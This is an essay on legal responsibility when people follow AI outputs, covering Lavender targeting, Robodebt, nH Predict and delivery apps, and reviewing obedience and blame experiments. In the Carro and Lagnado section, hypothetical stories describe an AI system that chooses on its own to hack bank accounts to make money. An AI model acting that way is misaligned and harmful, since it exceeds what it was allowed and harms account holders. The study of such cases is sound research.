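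The officers described heavy pressure to produce results, and one recalled the demand "Bring us more targets". That pressure may help explain why analysts hurried, and a court could consider it at sentencing, but it falls far short of the threat of death or serious injury that duress requires in international law. It is unclear what would have happened to an analyst who insisted on spending an hour on each name.

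### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people in this position, who plan or decide on an attack, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Israel has not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, which would bind Israel anyway.

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), warn that the speed and scale of these systems can squeeze out the human judgement on which the duty depends. On this view, a commander who demands more targets than analysts can examine is partly to blame for whatever they miss. Wolf accepts that human operators are essential but thinks the debate has concentrated on them too much. He divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages at which an army can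 reduce the risk of attacking a civilian:

- deciding which groups of people it may lawfully attack
- choosing a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets
- choosing the features by which to sort them
- sorting them
- identifying and locating the person before the attack

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage. If frequent changes of address are a poor sign of membership in an armed group, the people who choose the features can remove that one and prevent many errors. An analyst who sees only the final list can't remove it, and may not discover that it caused the errors even by reading each file carefully.

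The army and some Israeli commentators reply that critics should look at the whole targeting process, and that officers verify targets just as they would without AI. In principle, a 20-second check does matter less if another officer later examines the file for an hour, provided the later check addresses the same question. In Abraham's account, the next step was Where's Daddy?, which could show that a man's phone had reached his home but not whether he was a civilian.

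### Treating the system as a digital subordinate

A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Coco points out that the ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, and an analyst who believed the label had neither. Scharf and Bazzy want to close this gap with command responsibility, a doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard allows a court to convict a negligent commander.

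Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat a targeting system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders have to train human subordinates, stop them from committing violations and discipline them afterwards. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to distinguish civilians from combatants, and stopping violations would mean monitoring it and being able to override it. Software can't be disciplined, so discipline would apply to the responsible humans instead. Commanders also have a duty to seek out available information and may not rely unreasonably on what their subordinates tell them. Under this approach, a commander who knew about a 10% error rate and approved 20-second checks could not use the system's apparent reliability as a defence.

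Under this comparison, an analyst who accepted a digital subordinate's suggestion also could not describe it as a superior's order, because a soldier doesn't have to obey a subordinate. The analyst would have to point instead to the commander who had approved the list.

The proposal has a serious difficulty because command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no agency or intent. They cite the international lawyer Guido Acquaviva, who notes that the relevant article of the Rome Statute presupposes human subordinates. If the analyst honestly believed that the target was a militant, the analyst may not have committed a war crime either, so there would be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Scharf and Bazzy think judges can adapt the doctrine without a new treaty. But under the Rome Statute, judges must interpret the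 definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused, so a prosecutor who relied on treating software as a subordinate would be taking a risk.

Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the system. But command responsibility depends on effective control, a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. A programmer at a distant company may influence thousands of strikes but can't call one off, and usually doesn't know that one is about to happen. The proposal is much better suited to the officer who set the threshold and approved the checking procedure.

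Their other proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who contribute to its errors as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 for helping fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him under an article that requires a contribution to a crime by a group of people with a common purpose. Katanga's fighters intended to attack civilians, and the majority found that he knew it. An army that accepts some mistakes in a list of suspected militants may be reckless, but that alone does not mean it shares a purpose of killing civilians.

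Scharf and Bazzy are also inconsistent about fault. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of a guilty mind, because serious international crimes carry so much moral blame. They also criticise an older doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal for requiring only that a crime be reasonably foreseeable. But they would convict accessories who merely "should have known" that they were helping to bypass safeguards, which is close to the standard they criticise.

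Despite these objections, they are right that punishing only the analysts would leave the faulty procedure in place, and that the people who authorised it had more power to change it. The Rome Statute already covers a commander who deliberately uses unwitting analysts to kill civilians, because it makes people liable for crimes they commit through others, whether or not those others are guilty. A commander who merely tolerates a high error rate is harder to convict at the ICC, though national courts that accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict one.

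### Robodebt

Nearly everything about what the operators knew in the Gaza case is disputed. Australia's Robodebt scheme is much better documented. It used a simple calculation instead of machine learning, but its officials also passed on computer-generated demands to people who did not owe the money.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared people's benefit records with the annual incomes in their tax records and spread each income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The system divides her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, so it counts her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while she claimed benefits, although she was earning nothing. She has to repay money unless she can prove her real income. Staff used to make further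 checks before raising such debts. Automation allowed the department to go from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week.

The government stopped the practice in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on such averages was invalid. The Federal Court later found that the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be a lawful basis for debts. But the proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 indicated that no change in the law was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it there, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled.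 Morrison denies this. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

Ministers and senior officials therefore gave the real order, and the senior officials had good reason to doubt that it was lawful. In 2018 the Department of Social Services received draft advice from an outside law firm that the averaging was unlawful, and it never asked for a final version. This looks like an attempt to avoid confirming unwelcome advice, but a criminal court would still have to decide what each official believed.

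Frontline staff had much less access to the legal advice but saw more of the mistakes. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 with examples of how the system was producing false debts. She told the commission she thought the department was stealing from its customers. The same year, a whistleblower told Guardian Australia that staff were instructed not to correct errors they could see. An employee might not have known that averaging was unlawful in general, but one who could see payslips that contradicted a debt knew that particular demand was wrong.

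The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, finished its own inquiry in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. It named only Campbell, with 12 breaches, and her successor Renée Leon, with 13. The penalties for those still in the public service included reprimands, fines and demotions. The commission could not punish people who had left, including both former department heads. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. After its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision, it announced in February 2025 that it would investigate them.

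Leon's case suggests what could happen to an official who refused. She said that when ministers delayed, she directed staff to stop the averaging, and that Morrison, by then prime minister, ended her appointment two weeks later. He merged several departments at that time and four other department heads also lost their posts, so the timing doesn't prove that he was punishing her. Leon had a senior official's salary and direct access to ministers, while a compliance officer who refused to process debts risked losing a lower-paid job and had less chance of stopping the scheme.

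Taxpayers paid most of the bill. The government settled a class action in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million after victims' lawyers argued that officials had abused their office. Such settlements can compensate the victims but don't show which officials were at fault.

### nH Predict

The allegations about nH Predict, an algorithm used in American health insurance, concern formal penalties for frontline staff who disagreed with it, a subject the Robodebt inquiries barely cover. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, acquired the tool in 2020 when it bought the company naviHealth. nH Predict compares elderly patients with millions of earlier ones and estimates how many days they will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

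In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the medical news outlet STAT that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and had later tightened the target to 1%. For a stay estimated at 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company had fired her partly for missing it.

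A target like this makes a prediction close to an order, whatever the company calls it. Case managers could read the medical records and talk to the patient's therapists, so they had far more information than an analyst who sees a name for 20 seconds. If they saw that a patient could not yet walk, they knew the estimate was too low and couldn't claim ignorance. Their best explanation would be fear for their jobs, which the law seldom accepts as duress, though it could count heavily in their favour in disciplinary proceedings.

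UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide for informing families and care providers about the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Physicians employed by the company make the final decision to refuse payment. Both accounts could be true, because a physician may formally decide each case while relying on a file prepared by someone who would have missed a target by recommending a longer stay.

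The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth the same month. One was Gene Lokken, 91, who had broken his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying for his nursing home while he was still very weak, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died. The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, a figure based on how often patients win when they appeal a refusal.

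That figure doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the company refused 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those 20 probably have unusually strong cases or determined relatives, so their success reveals little about the other 9,980. Their success does suggest that the human review before the refusal often missed errors that a later reviewer found.

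In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee published better evidence about UnitedHealth's decisions as a whole. In 2020 the company refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay, and in 2022 it refused 22.7%. The increase came as naviHealth took on a larger role in these decisions, but other policy changes could explain part of it, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

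In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims in the lawsuit, mostly because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let two claims about the insurance contract go ahead. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and did not mention AI. The lawsuit therefore depends on whether the company kept its promise that people would decide. Later in 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the evidence it initially had to hand over. The company's performance targets and its records of disciplined staff could show whether case managers were really free to disagree, if the plaintiffs obtain them.

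### Delivery riders

Food delivery platforms use algorithms to assign orders and calculate how long each delivery should take. Couriers who are late can lose money or receive fewer orders, but a courier who runs a red light can tell at the time that it is wrong.

The most detailed account is *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020 after months of reporting on couriers for Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two largest delivery platforms. Riders said the time limits had become so short that they had to speed, run red lights or ride against the traffic. Some said the app's suggested route took them the wrong way along a road. Any rider who knew the road could see that following such a route was illegal.

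The article also described how riders' violations could make the time limits even shorter. Suppose a lawful journey takes 34 minutes and the limit is 32. Riders who want to avoid a penalty run a red light and arrive in 30. The system records the 30-minute journeys and lowers the limit, so riders who obey the law fall further behind. This can happen without any manager telling riders to break the law, but managers choose whether to train the system on journeys that involved violations, and they set the penalty for arriving late.

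Evidence from other countries is similar, though less specific. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London interviewed 48 people connected with gig driving and delivery in Britain and surveyed more than 200 drivers and riders. About four in ten survey respondents had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle, and many interviewees described pressure to hurry. But people with the worst experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group. Most couriers are also paid per delivery, which gives them a reason to speed even if the app sets no time limit. The studies therefore support the riders' claim that they work under dangerous pressure, but show less clearly how much of that pressure comes from the algorithm.

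An Italian case gives firmer evidence of how riders could lose out by putting something else ahead of the app. Deliveroo used to rank its riders there by reliability and let those with the best scores book shifts first. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that the ranking discriminated against riders, because it lowered the score of anyone who cancelled late or failed to turn up, even if they were ill or on strike. The case concerned missed shifts, not late deliveries, but it shows that a platform can use a score to penalise people for a legitimate choice without any manager looking at the reason.

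The rider still has no good defence to a traffic charge, because the red light is visible and losing a few orders is not duress. The police can stop a rider at the junction much more easily than they can investigate how a company calculates its time limits. After the Renwu article, Ele.me offered customers a button to give their rider five or ten more minutes, and Meituan said it would add eight minutes of flexibility to its limits. Critics objected that Ele.me was asking customers to solve a problem the company had created. In July 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms to stop using the strictest results of their algorithms as the standard for assessing riders, and to relax delivery times.

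## Experiments on whether people obey machines

The case managers at naviHealth and the couriers at Meituan took instructions from software, but they also had bosses to please and wages to earn. Psychologists can't remove the boss from a real workplace to see whether people would still follow the software's instructions, but in a laboratory they can give two groups the same instruction and change only whether it comes from a person or a machine.

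### Milgram's experiments

Most of these studies draw on the work of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University. For the version he published in 1963, he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, who thought they were helping with research on learning. Each had to press a switch to give another man an electric shock whenever that man made a mistake, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 volts each time. The other man was an actor in the next room, and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on, with phrases like "The experiment requires that you continue."

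According to *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, every volunteer in Milgram's experiment went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 (65%) went to the maximum of 450. Milgram thought obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct" (quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, 2026).

He then varied the setting, and obedience varied with it. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper about chatbots, lists some of the results.

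| Change to the experiment | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| A run-down office instead of Yale | About 47% |
| The victim in the same room | About 40% |
| The experimenter leaves the room | About 20% |
| Two fellow volunteers, both actors, refuse to go on | About 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree with each other | About 0% |

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how directly he gave orders and how far away he was.

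Milgram later explained his results by an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as an authority's instrument and no longer feel responsible for what they do. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers complied because they identified with the goals of the research. The table fits their view better, because a refusal by two strangers should not have made so much difference if an order simply stopped people from using their own judgement.

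### Robots and chatbots as authorities

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a robot in the experimenter's place. They tested 40 people in Poland, of whom 20 took orders from a professor and 20 from the robot. Ethical limits allowed only ten shock buttons, up to 150 volts. In both groups, 90% pressed all ten. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* adds that the two people who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

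In each group, 18 out of 20 people obeyed, so replacing the professor with a robot did not make most people stop. But with groups this small, the true rate for either could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%, and the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the robot and the professor. The result also doesn't mean that people have become more obedient than in Milgram's original experiment, where 65% obeyed to the end, because all 40 of his volunteers went past 150 volts too.

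The robot did less well at supervising dull office work. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment at the same university, in which 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a person. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, one after another, and anyone who paused for more than ten seconds got a verbal prompt to continue. SWPS University reports that people changed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. It also gives average times of 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 under the robot, but a few very slow participants probably inflated the second figure, since 224 files at that speed would take more than five hours. In an earlier version of the task at the University of Manitoba, 46% obeyed a small robot and 86% obeyed a human.

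A much larger study found almost no gap. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, recruited 977 Americans online and showed each of them 20 ten-cent coins that vanished one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed after 12 seconds, by which time they had lost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Of those who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who learned that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it.

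That is good evidence that people don't discount a rule because software wrote it. It is weaker evidence that they treat software as an authority, because a stranger on a recruitment site isn't an authority either. Many participants may follow any rule that appears in an experiment. The rule was also harmless, unlike an order to shock someone or to stop a disabled man's income.

People seem more willing to resist a plainly unethical instruction when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 participants. Two of the experiments, one of them with money at stake, compared a human supervisor with an AI supervisor, and in both, participants were less willing to follow the AI's unethical instructions. This was partly because participants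 saw less of a mind in the AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were also less willing to take an AI supervisor's advice to behave well, because they worried less about how it would judge them.

In Vallini's terms, these results suggest that an AI instruction has little coercive force of its own, because people care less about a machine's opinion of them than about a person's. The instruction may still guide them if they believe the machine is better informed than they are.

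### Advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot's opinion would sway people's decisions to kill in a simulation. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that its opinions were random.

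When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, which is little better than chance. A second experiment with virtual robots found the same tendency, and slightly more trust in the most humanlike one.

If the robot had been 90% accurate, participants would have done well to defer to it in most disagreements. Because it was guessing, it was right in only about 28% of them. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they had no evidence for assuming the robot was competent. Those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and Holbrook and colleagues infer that people did so at least partly because they thought it was competent, and not just out of deference. In law, that would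 make their error a mistake of fact.

Participants also reported less confidence in the answers they gave up (49 out of 100) than in those they kept (66). This may explain why an Australian study had a different result. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted what they saw, the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. An operator's claim that the machine overrode their judgement is therefore more believable if the evidence was ambiguous.

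Training might help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed it in 6.5% of cases and the civilians in 11.6%. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to either group. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

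Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education made them better judges of when to trust advice, but accept that they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets had less reason to change their answers, whoever was advising them, because they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The same paper cites a finding that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. These include errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the system gave no warning. An office that improves its software may therefore make its staff worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

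### Changing people's moral views

Holbrook's participants disagreed with the robot about a fact. Other experiments asked whether AI advice can change people's minds about what is right.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would mean four million deaths and sacrificing all the soldiers six million, with compromises in between. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 49% of the cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again.

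Hardly any of the cadets said they were just following the adviser. Several in the robot's group said the opposite, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", yet cadets in that group changed their answers as often as those in the other. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered aloud in a video call with six actors, who all gave the same unpopular answer to most of the questions. The remaining two groups heard those answers from what they thought was an AI system but was actually a researcher playing recordings. One of these two groups also heard a sentence or two of moral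 reasoning with the answers.

The AI's answers without reasons had the least influence. On a scale where lower scores meant more conformity, the score was 1.56 for these answers, 1.23 for the AI's answers with reasons, and 1.12 for the human majority. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference.

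The participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the video-call group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have gone along with the human majority to avoid embarrassment, and with the reasoned AI answers because they found them convincing. One participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons said, "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

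If this holds outside the laboratory, the form of an instruction affects which plea an operator can make. A caseworker whose screen displays a persuasive paragraph about why a hospital stay is no excuse may come to believe it, which would help her if the offence requires knowledge. But the paragraph is not evidence that she acted under pressure.

### Feeling less responsible

Operators may also feel that the decision was not fully theirs. In the 2025 study *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI system, and with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions followed the system's leaning. They also said they felt less responsible when either system helped them.

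The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it, or indirectly through their perception of time. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that people perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. By this indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases, even though they claimed less responsibility when they had AI support.

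Human orders can have a different effect. *Only giving orders?* reports that obeying a coercive command lowers the indirect measure of agency, whatever the social status of the person giving it. The comparison is loose because the cadets' AI systems only advised them, but it is one more sign that following software differs from giving in to a person.

None of this shows that the cadets were less able to refuse. To excuse someone for having had no fair chance to act otherwise, a court needs evidence that they lacked that chance, and feeling less responsible is poor evidence of that. The feeling may even add to the danger, if people take less care over a decision they think belongs to the machine.

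### The humans behind the machine

In each of these experiments, people had put the machine in its role. Volunteers who took orders from the Polish robot knew that a university had invited them and could assume that its staff would not let a robot injure anyone. The study therefore measured obedience to a robot that a respected institution had put in charge, and it can't show whether people would obey a robot that no person or institution had put in charge.

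This is realistic for the caseworker, whose office also chose the system and told her to use it, but less so for a stranger who takes a job from an AI agent online. A better test of the machine's own authority would have a professor walk in and say the robot was wrong. Obedience collapsed when two of Milgram's experimenters disagreed, which suggests it would collapse here too, but both of those experimenters were human.

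Holbrook's participants also knew they were killing nobody, although they said they took the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoids this problem by having volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders, without any deception. A study in which a machine gives those orders would be more informative than another one with a fake shock generator.

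Simulated harm probably makes compliance look more common than it would be if the victims were real. But the participants could also leave without losing a job, and no manager was counting their overrides, which has the opposite effect. A court therefore can't use the results to estimate how many case managers would resist a target like the one at naviHealth.

### Whether common obedience should excuse

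If, despite these limits, most people would follow a harmful AI instruction, one might argue that a defendant who followed one has met the standard in the law of duress, which asks what a person of reasonable firmness would have done. On a jury of 12 people like Milgram's volunteers, about eight would have gone to 450 volts. It seems unfair for them to convict someone for a weakness that most of them share, since people who never received such an instruction may only have been luckier. Hart's principle that people should have a fair chance to avoid punishment also supports an excuse, if the pull of authority is as strong as Milgram thought.

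But reasonable firmness is a standard for how people should respond to pressure, so it doesn't depend on how most people do respond. If most drivers broke the speed limit on a road, speeding there would not become careful driving. Duress also requires a grave threat, and Milgram's volunteers faced none. His results show how easily people do harm without a threat. That is worrying, but it is not evidence that the volunteers could not have refused.

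Many people do refuse dishonest instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 study, human agents were told to cheat on someone else's behalf and earned more if they complied. They fully complied with blatantly dishonest instructions only about 25% to 40% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*. The therapist of Tony Lagouranis, a former American army interrogator, brought up Milgram to relieve his guilt about what he had done in war. He recalls, in a passage quoted in *Shock Treatment*, that she made it sound as if people in that position had no choice, "and I knew that was wrong".

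The same figures can also be used to argue against an excuse. If people feel a strong pull to comply, the law should give them a strong reason to resist, and an excuse would remove that reason. Milgram's variations show that compliance can change. *Feeling Obliged to Follow* reports an experiment in which 615 employees received an ethically doubtful rule that helped their organisation. Reminding them of their role at work made those most accepting of hierarchy more compliant, but messages encouraging them to think for themselves removed this effect.

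People could also involve an AI system in a decision in order to have an excuse. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which participants had to share money with someone else and could let an AI system take part in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. If the law also let operators shift responsibility to an AI system, an operator with a selfish motive would have good reason to ask for a recommendation first.

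None of these experiments tested whether the threat of punishment makes people resist, which weakens this argument. The threat probably has little effect on people who don't realise there is anything to resist, like the participants who trusted Holbrook's random robot. It could also make operators reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A law that punished operators only for following bad recommendations would encourage mistakes of this kind.

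The case for pushing people to resist is therefore strongest when they can see that what they are told to do is wrong. The Polish volunteers knew, or thought they knew, that they were hurting someone, and a caseworker who has read the hospital letter is in the same position. The fact that 90% of people would do the same is no reason for the law to approve of what she did. It is a better argument for a lighter sentence, because an offence that most people would have committed in her place reveals little about her character.

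When people can't see the wrong, the experiments bear instead on how much vigilance negligence law can reasonably demand. Holbrook's results would help an operator who had a few seconds to interpret a blurred image and no way to check the machine's answer. They would help the caseworker much less if the letter was in the file and she had time to open it.

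## Experiments on how observers blame people who follow AI

If an operator's decision comes to light, disciplinary panels, judges and, in the United States, juries of ordinary citizens decide whether the operator took reasonable care. Researchers have studied how observers react by letting volunteers punish each other in experiments involving money and by asking them to judge invented cases.

### Punishing people who took selfish advice

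In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between a selfish option, keeping 100 points worth £4, and keeping 60 points while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice to take one of the options, written by either another participant or GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the possible choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each one, and each point spent took three from the person who had made that choice.

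Observers spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from the AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). Given the sample size, a true difference between the two of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

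The judges did hold selfish people slightly more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human. Leib and colleagues suggest that this gap may have been too small for the judges to pay to act on it. The judges also had to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser, but they could punish only the person.

In legal terms, the lighter punishment resembles mitigation. The people who chose the selfish option knew its effects and faced no threat, and the judges left about four-fifths of the punishment in place. The judges also spent slightly more on punishing people who had been generous against selfish advice (about 2.2 points) than on punishing people who had been generous without advice (1.9). Some observers may dislike people ignoring advice, even when doing so helps someone.

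### Who observers blame when an AI gives the order

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a much more serious wrong than keeping money from a charity. They asked British and American participants about a person and an AI system that were both involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. The scales were separate, so participants could blame one more without blaming the other less.

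| Story | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides for itself to seek money, and hacks | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the human to hack, and the human does | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

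Participants blamed a person who hacked the accounts on an AI's instruction as much as one who ordered an AI to do it. They blamed an AI that carried out the same order far less. Carro and Lagnado think the difference comes from perceived autonomy, because people can refuse an instruction and participants may have seen the software as doing what it was told. The high blame rating for the human who obeyed also fits the manifest illegality test, since anyone would know that hacking bank accounts is a crime.

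None of the stories had one human instructing another, so the results can't show whether an AI's order reduces a person's blame less than a human's order would. The punishment experiment suggests the difference would be small, but it tested advice, not orders.

Participants also blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests. In another version, the AI system consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user still asked only for money.

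In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as lost data or a leaked manuscript. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself, and a third of them gave the system some of it. They then divided the fault again after learning that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault. They often moved the system's share to the victim and the user, although neither had done anything more to deserve it. Since a court can't make software pay damages, an operator could also be assigned extra fault if jurors feel that somebody has to be at fault.

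### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

In most of these stories, somebody knowingly did wrong. Medical cases usually involve an honest mistake, and the legal test is whether a reasonable doctor could have made it.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

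Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them. This is the newest published study on the question, but participants answered in 2023 and 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

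| What the doctor did | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

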